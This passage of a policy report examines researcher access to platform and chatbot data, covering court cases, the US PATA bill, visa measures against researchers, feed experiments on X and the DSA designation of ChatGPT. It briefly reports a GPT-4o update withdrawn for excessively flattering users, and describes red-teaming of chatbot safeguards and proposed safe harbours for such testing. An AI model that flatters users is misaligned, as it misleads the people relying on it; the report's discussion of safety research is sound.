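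The High Court dismissed the challenge on 30 October and rejected the argument that the demands were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety data demands* (2026). TikTok said it was considering the judgment.

The ruling gives researchers no access. The companies must send the figures to Ofcom, which chooses the questions and faces legal limits on sharing business information. Even if Ofcom published the totals, they wouldn't show how exposure was spread across users, and researchers couldn't check how each company had counted.

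The case may still help researchers indirectly. X had said that complying would cost it millions of pounds. If companies make the same objection to a researcher access scheme, the government can cite this case, in which the argument failed. But a court may accept a heavier burden on companies when a regulator is checking a whole industry than when one university team is doing research.

### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

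No US federal law gives researchers a right to platform data. The main proposal is the US Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), or PATA, which Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Bill Cassidy introduced on 1 December 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* traces the bill to a 2021 draft and a first introduction in 2022.

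PATA would cover platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users. Researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of US science. If the NSF approved a project and its researchers, the platform would have to supply the data. According to PolicySoup's *S. 3292 (119th)*, the FTC would set the privacy and security rules, and platforms that complied would also get legal protection.

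The NSF is better equipped than a media regulator to judge research proposals, but as part of the federal government it can come under political pressure. In April 2025 it cancelled grants for research on misinformation and said it would not support work that could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech. Under that policy, it might reject the projects PATA is meant to enable.

The bill's other main provision is a safe harbour for people who collect data without a platform's help. According to PolicyRisk, it would protect researchers and journalists from lawsuits by platforms over collecting publicly available information. To qualify, they would have to work in the public interest, use permitted methods, take reasonable steps to protect privacy and use the data only for their stated purpose. The safe harbour would exclude some sensitive material, such as biometric and genetic data.

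If a university team that scraped X met these conditions, the safe harbour should defeat a claim for liquidated damages. But it wouldn't stop X from blocking the scraper or give the team access to data that X doesn't display.

The bill would also require platforms to give the public access to an ad library, content moderation statistics, real-time data on viral posts and descriptions of ranking algorithms (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency*, 2026).

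The Senate referred PATA to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The bill tracker wtfvote.us's entry, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, still listed the referral as the latest action in mid-2026, and the bill appears not to have advanced since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Congress could also pass the safe harbour separately. In 2025 Coons drafted one as an amendment to a Senate bill on child sexual exploitation. A separate safe harbour would be a smaller reform, but it would need no approval from the NSF and would raise fewer constitutional problems.

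### The First Amendment and compelled disclosure

If PATA passed, platforms would probably challenge its disclosure rules under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The companies argue that choosing which posts to carry is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's. If they have to explain those decisions to the government, officials can use the answers to pressure them over lawful speech.

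States reply that businesses routinely have to disclose facts about their products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial information about a service, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Platforms usually argue that courts should apply a much stricter test to them instead.

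The results so far depend heavily on what a law makes companies disclose:

- **Maryland:** In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked a law requiring websites to publish details of the political ads they carried. Newspapers had brought the case, and the court did not decide whether the state could apply the law to Facebook or Google.
- **Texas and Florida:** In 2022 two appeals courts accepted general disclosure duties, including regular reports on content moderation in Texas. They disagreed about whether platforms could be made to explain each removal. In 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because the lower courts had not considered the full range of what the laws covered. It said a duty to explain individual decisions is unconstitutional if it unduly burdens expression.
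- **California:** In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a law requiring platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that this would probably force companies to take positions on controversial subjects. California later settled and gave up those requirements.

The California ruling is a serious obstacle to any law that requires platforms to report how much misinformation they removed, because a company must first decide what counts as misinformation. A requirement to report how many times a feed showed each post involves no such judgement and fits *Zauderer* better. Researchers could then classify the posts themselves.

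PATA's duty to describe ranking algorithms looks more vulnerable to a compelled-speech objection than its duty to give approved researchers existing records. A platform could still object that those records reveal its editorial choices, and courts have not settled that question. The safe harbour largely avoids the compelled-speech objection because it doesn't require platforms to disclose anything.

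### Congressional subpoenas

Some US politicians regard research on misinformation as a threat to free speech and have used government powers against researchers. In 2023 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that the Observatory lost its funding and leadership under pressure from the inquiry, document demands and private lawsuits, and eventually wound down. The subcommittee made similar demands of other researchers.

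Congress had a legitimate reason to investigate, because the Observatory had helped report misleading election posts to platforms, and officials would violate the First Amendment if they used researchers to force the removal of lawful speech. But a subpoena can deter research even if nobody did anything wrong, because a university has to pay lawyers and search years of emails whatever the inquiry finds.

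### Visa measures against researchers and campaigners

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. In December the State Department extended the policy to applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign staff. It told consular staff to check whether applicants had worked on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or online safety and, if they had, to seek grounds for refusing the visa.

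When the Commission fined X that month, Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people". On 23 December he barred five people from the United States, accusing them of leading efforts to make American platforms suppress viewpoints they opposed:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk in 2024 about penalties under EU law;
- Imran Ahmed, the British head of CCDH;
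- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation;
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German non-profit that helps people targeted by online abuse.

Ahmed was already living in Washington as a permanent resident, and Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that Ahmed sued, arguing that the government was punishing him for protected speech, and that a judge temporarily blocked his detention.

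The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include CCDH and the Global Disinformation Index, challenged the whole policy in March 2026. The government told the court that it was protecting Americans from foreign censorship and that people with no ties to a foreign government who merely advocated content moderation had nothing to fear. The coalition answered that research and advocacy are protected speech and that the policy punished people for their views.

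Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States, and he considered Breton a closer case than the others. But the government had not linked any of the private researchers and campaigners to such conduct. Its public reasons for acting against the five included a report on hate speech and a petition for researchers' access to platform data. Boasberg found that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, because a foreigner who wanted less moderation had no comparable reason to worry.

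The US government's claim of censorship is strongest where a foreign regulator can fine an American company for leaving lawful American speech online. It is much weaker against a non-profit that publishes a report, even one that urges advertisers to leave a platform, because the advertisers and the platform can ignore it. It is weaker still against requests for data, since a platform can supply data without removing any posts.

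Boasberg did not rule on the individual cases. Judge Loretta Preska later dismissed Ahmed's suit, on 8 September, because a recent appeals court ruling meant she had no jurisdiction, although she said he "very well may have valid causes of action". *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026) reports that she kept the ban on detaining him for five more working days so that he could appeal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate asked her to extend the ban.

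The wider policy was still suspended in the autumn. On 4 November the court granted the coalition's request to clarify that the suspension covered a disputed paragraph, according to the docket in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

The coalition told the court that some foreign members had narrowed their research, avoided conferences or stopped speaking publicly, and a few planned to leave the country. The coalition had also suspended its in-person events in the United States. American members also suffered when foreign colleagues withdrew from joint projects. This evidence comes from the party suing the government and doesn't show how many of the coalition's roughly 500 members changed their plans. Boasberg nevertheless found it strong enough to show that the policy was deterring research.

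## Collecting data without the platform's cooperation

Researchers who can't get data from a platform can record what it shows to their own test accounts or to volunteers. They can also change what those volunteers see and measure the effect. These methods can show which posts appeared in a feed and in what order, information that official research tools leave out.

### Sockpuppet accounts

Researchers give each sockpuppet account a location and a history of views or likes, then have software scroll through the feed and save every post. They can create two accounts that differ only in their apparent politics and compare the feeds. Bekavac and Mayer point out that saving posts as they appear also preserves those that are later deleted.

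In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether TikTok treated the two parties' supporters alike. Every week for 27 weeks, they set up accounts on 21 phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

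The accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Differences in likes, shares and follower counts did not explain the gap.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes how fragile the method is. Only 323 of 567 attempted runs produced usable data, because phones lost their connection or TikTok identified accounts as bots. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024, and the researchers could not study the period after the election.

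The Republican channels that the accounts watched at the start belonged more often to independent creators, and the Democratic channels belonged more often to officeholders, so TikTok may have responded to the style of the videos as well as to party. The study covers only an account's first days, and it can't show whether TikTok intended the difference.

Sockpuppet accounts may not behave like real people, and *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) argues that researchers can't generalise from them without comparing them with real users. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 TikTok users and found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their side. This supports the sockpuppet result, although people's memories of their feeds are only a rough check.

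Some researchers now have AI models operate the accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes agents whose personas come from survey data. If researchers run the same persona under two conditions, the model's own tendencies should affect both runs and largely cancel out. That makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how many real people resemble the persona. Sockpuppet results can also go out of date quickly. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) adds that such audits are often hard to reproduce and concentrate on English-language content and the United States.

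### Donated data exports

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company has a month to respond. Volunteers can then give researchers the file, which may list the videos they watched, their searches and their likes. Because the file covers past activity, volunteers recruited after an unexpected event can still provide data from the time of the event, which sockpuppet accounts created afterward can't.

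The law doesn't specify what the file must look like. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared the viewing histories that three platforms supply.

| | YouTube | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | The account's lifetime | About 6 months | At most 2 weeks |
| Link to each item | Yes | Yes | No |
| Creator's name | Yes | No | Yes |
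| Identifies advertisements | Yes | No | Yes |

An Instagram user who requests their data after a two-month campaign gets only the last two weeks. The file lists the accounts whose posts they saw but doesn't link to the posts, so researchers may be unable to identify them. TikTok provides links, but researchers still have to retrieve each video, and some will have disappeared. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found that TikTok's Research API is an unreliable way to retrieve the videos.

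Karnam and colleagues also checked the files' accuracy by browsing the three platforms with sockpuppet accounts for a month and comparing their own logs with the exports. TikTok's files matched the logs, but Instagram's and YouTube's had gaps. A researcher who relied on the incomplete files could wrongly conclude that a user never saw a post that was missing from them.

Exports also leave out some of what a company knows about a post. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) examined the TikTok data available to researchers studying interference in Romania's election. Donated files included a label for paid partnerships that the Research API omitted. Neither source included users' reports, TikTok's moderation decisions or the characteristics its systems had detected in a video.

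### Recording extensions and permanent panels

A browser extension can copy pages as a volunteer views them. New York University's Ad Observer did this with political ads on Facebook. This method captures a real person's feed, including the order of the posts and any labels. Researchers can also survey the volunteer and link the answers to the posts they saw, which Meta's research environment has largely prevented.

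Most teams recruit volunteers for a single study, but the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University keeps a permanent panel that other academics can apply to use. According to the observatory's *For Researchers*, about 10,000 people have taken part since November 2022, and 2,000–3,000 are currently active. Its browser extension records the pages participants visit and saves copies of pages from sites such as Google, YouTube and X. Its phone apps record which apps participants use and for how long.

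By May 2026 the Observatory had opened its data on web searches, browsing time and conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026). It still planned to release its data on social media and phone apps.

A permanent panel makes it much faster to check earlier findings. The Observatory's team repeated a study of Google Search in a few weeks, whereas the original had taken years. The repeat study had about three times as many users, and the team again found that strong partisans' choices of news differed more than the search results Google showed them.

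But panels are expensive to maintain and don't represent the public well. Quintana Mathé's *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet* puts the average cost at about $50 a participant and the dropout rate at roughly 21% a month. At that rate, only about 240 of 1,000 recruits would remain after six months. Keeping 2,500 people active would mean replacing 525 of them every month, which would cost about $26,000 each time.

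In 2024, people with no education beyond high school made up 17% of the Observatory's active participants, compared with 38% of the population. People aged 65 and over made up 7%, compared with 22%. The panel also leaned liberal and included many people who regularly take surveys for money. Researchers can give underrepresented groups more weight, but this doesn't correct for differences they haven't measured, such as how people who accept monitoring differ from those who refuse.

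Privacy is another reason people refuse. *GESIS Surf* (2026) describes an open-source extension for long-running panels that masks sensitive details on the volunteer's device before sending anything to researchers. Other teams could use it to build panels outside the United States.

### Reordering users' feeds on X

Recordings alone can't show whether a feed changed anyone's views, since people who see hostile political posts may already have been hostile. To find out, researchers have to experiment with the feed.

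*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested, without help from X, whether hostile political posts make people dislike the opposing party. A browser extension intercepted each volunteer's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where an AI model scored the political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. The server then sent back a reordered feed, which delayed loading by about three seconds when a volunteer first opened X.

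The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. They saw X's normal feed for the first three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

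| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that a change of this size corresponds to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. But the confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as estimated. The two results point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were the cause, so they support each other. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what the researchers wanted.

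The experiment shows that the position of hostile posts in a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents. It did not measure how much hostility X's own algorithm causes, because every group's feed started from that algorithm. Participants completed the final survey the day after the experiment, so it is also unclear how long the effect lasted.

The researchers had no access to X's full pool of posts, so the only hostile posts they could add were ones that had appeared in other participants' feeds. They also could not change feeds in X's phone app. On one recruitment service, 4,293 people began the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others were using phones or unsupported browsers. The team also excluded people whose feeds contained little politics, about a quarter of those screened, so the effect on the average X user could be smaller.

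### A longer test on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Its 9,386 participants either kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternative rankings. These included rankings that favoured constructive posts and one that added news from reliable sources.

On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Part of that came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees, compared with 2.11 in the X experiment.

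The smaller effect is unsurprising because some of the rankings changed feeds less directly than pushing down nearly all hostile posts, and participants could still see their normal feeds on their phones, where most social media use takes place. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for political violence or on knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a less divisive ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

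More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, which makes the comparison more reliable. But the people who stayed may still differ from ordinary users.

Extensions can also replace posts instead of reordering them. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes one that inserts researchers' own content into Reddit pages. Only the participant sees this content, and their votes and comments go to the researchers, not to Reddit. A team could use this to test whether AI-written comments change people's minds without publishing the comments. The alternative is to post the comments on the live platform. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that people in such studies often don't know they are taking part. Their reactions are more natural, but they haven't agreed to the experiment.

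### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm X actually used. X let users choose between its algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the study. Most didn't have to install anything, so the experiment wasn't limited to desktop users.

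About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed described the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime and took a more pro-Russian view of the war in Ukraine. On an index of these attitudes, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

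People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed shifted by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This group was about three times larger, so the study was probably large enough to detect a similar effect.

Gauthier and colleagues used an extension to collect posts from several hundred participants' algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. People who switched the algorithm on also began following more conservative activists, so they would still see those activists' posts if they later returned to the chronological feed.

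This could explain why Meta's 2020 election studies found no political effect when they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Users had already spent years choosing accounts to follow with the algorithm's help. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may also respond differently to political posts. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

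Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, this team found no effect on hostility between parties. The results are compatible because Piccardi's team greatly altered the number of hostile posts and left most of the feed alone, while switching to X's algorithm changed the whole mix of posts, including news and entertainment. The algorithm can therefore influence opinions on current events without making people dislike the other party more.

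The researchers couldn't see what appeared in most participants' feeds or check which feed those participants used. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The sample was also too small to compare effects reliably across groups, although the results suggest that Republicans and independents changed their views more than Democrats. X could have altered the algorithm during the study without anyone outside the company knowing. The results describe X in 2023, a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

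### Costs, coverage and legal risk

| Method | Cost | Sample bias | Phone apps | Legal exposure | Ability to show cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sockpuppet accounts | Equipment and constant maintenance | No real users | Yes, if run on phones | Contested, because false details can breach the terms | Shows what changes a feed, not what changes beliefs |
| Donated exports | Recruiting volunteers and checking files | People willing to share their histories | Yes, but with missing details | Low, because users have a legal right to the data | None without an experiment |
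| Recording extensions and apps | About $50 a participant at the Observatory | Too few older and less educated people at the Observatory | Limited | Contested, as Facebook's action against Ad Observer shows | None without an experiment |
| Reordering extensions | $20 a participant in the X experiment, plus servers and AI scoring | Desktop users willing to install software | No | Contested, for the same reason as recording | Strong for the change tested |
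| Assigned feed settings | Payments to a large survey panel | Active users willing to switch | Yes | Low, unless researchers also scrape data | Strong, but only for settings the platform offers |

### Whether researchers still need platform data

Piccardi and colleagues present their extension as a "platform-independent method" for research that only the companies could do before. The Observatory's organisers describe their panel as a way to do research without relying on platforms' generosity. If volunteers can supply records of their own feeds and take part in experiments, a platform might argue that researchers no longer need its data.

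For some questions, that argument is fairly strong. A panel can show what its members saw across several platforms, while official tools cover one company's services at a time and omit much of what appears on screen. Researchers can also choose which rankings to test and don't have to trust a company's account of its own experiment. If members of a large, representative panel hardly ever see a type of post, it probably isn't reaching much of the public.

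Rare events are harder to study. Suppose a platform with 200 million users shows a false notice about polling stations to one user in 10,000. The notice reaches 20,000 people, but a random panel of 2,500 users has a 78% chance of including none of them. The company could search its own records for everyone who saw the notice.

Small communities, which propaganda often targets, cause a similar problem. A community that makes up 1% of the population would have about 25 members in the same panel. The Observatory doesn't let researchers export results based on fewer than 30 people, a sensible privacy rule that would prevent them from reporting on this community. Recruiting more of its members would help, but researchers would need to know in advance which community to study.

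Panels are particularly bad at finding coordinated accounts. If twenty accounts each post the same sentence once, and each post reaches 100 people on a platform with 50 million users, a random panel of 2,500 has less than a 1% chance of recording at least two of the posts. Anyone who noticed the repetition would still need platform-wide data to find the other accounts. Ichikawa and colleagues could measure the network they found on X only because they had a full archive of posts.

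Independent methods also depend on platforms more than they appear to. TikTok's bot detection cut short the sockpuppet study, and X could prevent a repeat of the feed experiment by removing the chronological option. Changes to a website's code can stop a browser extension from working.

Experiments on volunteers also can't show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Politicians and popular creators might start posting differently to suit the new ranking, and users might see different posts because their friends were sharing different things. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to strengthen their result, but couldn't measure them in their experiment. A platform could measure them by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions and leaving it alone in others.

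## Access to AI chatbots and their conversations

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users. Their conversations with it are private, so researchers have no public posts to record.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A researcher can ask ChatGPT about an election and save the reply, but a voter who asks the same question may get a different one. The model generates text partly at random, so the wording, and sometimes the facts, can change from one minute to the next. ChatGPT also adapts to the user. It can use a "memory" of earlier sessions (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). Even without memory, if a person mentions their job, location or political leanings, ChatGPT uses those details later in the conversation. A researcher who asks a single question from a new account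 sees none of this personalization.

Updates also change a chatbot's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. An audit that week would have described a version that OpenAI withdrew before the results came out.

Researchers can send thousands of questions through OpenAI's API, but the API supplies the model without the rest of the consumer product. In the app, OpenAI adds its own instructions and stored information about the user, and ChatGPT can search the web without being asked. Since 24 August 2026, users on free and low-cost plans in 31 markets have also been shown ads beneath answers. A study run through the API would miss the ads and could easily misjudge which news sites ChatGPT cites to ordinary users.

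### Usage studies, donated chats and audits

AI companies publish the largest studies. In 2025 OpenAI published an analysis of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, which software had sorted by topic and purpose. The analysis left out people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their chats, so it probably under-represents users who worry about privacy. Anthropic publishes similar studies of its chatbot Claude in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index.

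In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) object that outsiders can't re-analyse these studies because the companies choose the categories and release only summary statistics. Broad categories can hide the uses that matter most to a study of public discourse. OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" category, for example, doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice.

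To see what OpenAI's categories contain, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. They sorted the conversations into those categories, then used separate software to group them by topic without a preset list. The second method identified current affairs as a distinct use in Nigeria, which OpenAI's list had merged into a broader category. The donors were online gig workers, two-thirds of them men, and their median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil, so the results don't describe any of these countries as a whole.

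Donated histories can also show how a chatbot directs a conversation. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 825,672 exchanges from 300 people in the United States and four EU countries. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. A chatbot that proposes the next question has some control over what its user reads about. But users can follow a suggestion without changing their minds, and longer conversations contain more suggestions to follow. The study required participants to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users.

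WildChat-4.8M, a public dataset, is much larger. Its creators offered free chatbot access to people who agreed to have their chats recorded. It covers April 2023 to July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which used its 37,845 Australian conversations. Nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation, and conversations averaged 1.7 exchanges, compared with 6.0 in the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also avoid personal or political questions. One release omits conversations flagged as toxic, which researchers would need to study hateful propaganda.

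Researchers can audit chatbots without access to anyone's private chats. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists rated about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The figure is for products from mid-2025, and newer models may do better or worse. It also depends on the questions the broadcasters chose, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get a bad answer.

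| Evidence | Size | Who controls it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 usage study | 1.5 million conversations | OpenAI | Leaves out people who opted out of model training |
| Histories donated to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people | The researchers | Mostly young, male, paid online workers |
| WildChat-4.8M | 4.7 million conversations | Public | Users knew that others would read their chats |
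| Broadcasters' audit | About 3,000 answers | The broadcasters | Journalists chose the questions |

None of these sources gives outsiders a representative record of political conversations. If 1% of ChatGPT's users asked about an election in a given week, that would be 12 million people worldwide, but only about 12 or 13 in a panel of 1,252 donors, too few to compare supporters of different parties.

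### Limits on automated testing

Companies' terms restrict the most realistic kind of audit, in which software operates the consumer app as a person would. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms, users could not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms banned access by bots and scripts except through its API or with its permission. Both companies could suspend accounts that broke their terms.

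Researchers can still type questions into the app by hand, which works for a few thousand answers but not for a study that repeats each question hundreds of times, on accounts with different histories, throughout a campaign. The API permits automation, but researchers who use it have to build their own imitation of the app's search and memory.

Researchers who test a chatbot's safeguards also risk having the company close their account before the study ends. A team that asks for fifty versions of a false story about polling stations, for example, looks much like a propagandist. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that such enforcement deters honest researchers from investigating weaknesses that malicious users continue to exploit.

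Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour, under which a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. They also propose a technical safe harbour, under which the company would agree not to suspend those people's accounts. They concede that companies would need an inexpensive way to tell researchers from impostors, and suggest reviewing projects in advance, or at least reconsidering suspensions that researchers dispute. In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another group of colleagues called for standard reports of AI flaws, protection for the people who submit them, and a centre to pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw.

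Companies have adopted parts of this. After an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its promise to security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. Anthropic has paid invited outsiders to find ways around its models' safeguards. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe-harbour text for AI research that its clients can adopt.

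These measures grew out of computer security, where a researcher finds a specific flaw and the company fixes it. They fit research on public discourse less well. A team that measures whether a chatbot describes one party more warmly than another may have no single flaw to report, and the company may dispute that the result is a flaw. For long-running audits, the technical safe harbour matters more than a promise not to sue, because that promise doesn't stop the company from closing a researcher's account.

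### ChatGPT's designation under the DSA

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, after OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline for OpenAI's new duties as "by January 2027", while PPC Land (2026) puts it at the end of December. Researchers should be able to rely on Article 40 of the Act from about the start of 2027.

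It is much less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts, "including by searching the web", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The legal scholar Tobias Mast noted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) that the Commission had not yet published the decision, so early commentators had only a short press statement to interpret.

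Commentators disagree about whether ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA covers its conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that the designation leaves most conversation uncovered. On this reading, the DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of local candidates but may not when the user discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated the search and chat functions. They also argue that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks a company must assess, along with those of its service, under Article 34.

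The broader reading seems better, at least for assessing risks. ChatGPT can start a search automatically, so one conversation can move in and out of search without the user choosing to. The same model writes the answer in both cases. A rule that applied to only some replies would be hard for OpenAI to follow and for a regulator to check. But the user figure that triggered the designation counts only people who used search, which would support an argument by OpenAI that the Commission designated only search.

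The Commission could have avoided part of this dispute by also treating ChatGPT as a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued for a hybrid classification in *Between Search and Platform* because ChatGPT stores what users type and hosts custom versions that users build. As Stan explains, the drawback is that platform law protects companies from liability for other people's content, and OpenAI might have claimed that protection for text its own model wrote.

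### What "publicly accessible" could mean for a chatbot

Article 40(12) probably doesn't cover private conversations, because they aren't publicly accessible in the ordinary sense. It is more likely to cover two smaller sets of material, the custom chatbots that users publish and the conversations they share through a public link.

Researchers need to handle shared conversations carefully. In 2025, thousands of them appeared in Google's results, some containing intimate details, and OpenAI withdrew the option that let search engines find them. In *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Daphne Keller discusses a similar problem with people who post publicly but expect few viewers. She would let researchers use such posts within limits suited to each project, based on Article 40(8), which requires research to be necessary and proportionate. Under that approach, a team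 could count which news sites ChatGPT cites in shared conversations but discard the users' own words.

The right could be far more useful if it covered the answers ChatGPT gives to anyone who asks. Article 40(12) expressly applies to search engines, whose results also appear only after someone types a query. If results produced on request never counted as public, researchers could get very little from search engines under this right. By the same logic, a qualified researcher should be able to question ChatGPT's search function and record the answers.

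The DSA's definition of a search engine allows results "in any format", and the Commission has already accepted that ChatGPT meets that definition. OpenAI could still argue that search results point to existing pages, while a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until a user requests it. If regulators reject that argument, OpenAI's ban on automated extraction could conflict with Article 40(12), just as the Commission found that X's scraping ban did. That finding isn't settled, because X is challenging it in court.

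The designation should also produce a public archive of ads. OpenAI lets advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations where their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include these hints because they would show whether a company had asked to advertise to people describing their symptoms. OpenAI may argue that it need not disclose the hints, because they describe conversations and the law requires it to disclose only which groups of people an ad targets.

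### Whether vetted researchers could obtain chat logs

Article 40(4) covers non-public data, so conversation logs aren't excluded just because they are private. A vetted researcher could, for instance, request logs to study harm to elections. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, would decide on the request because OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin.

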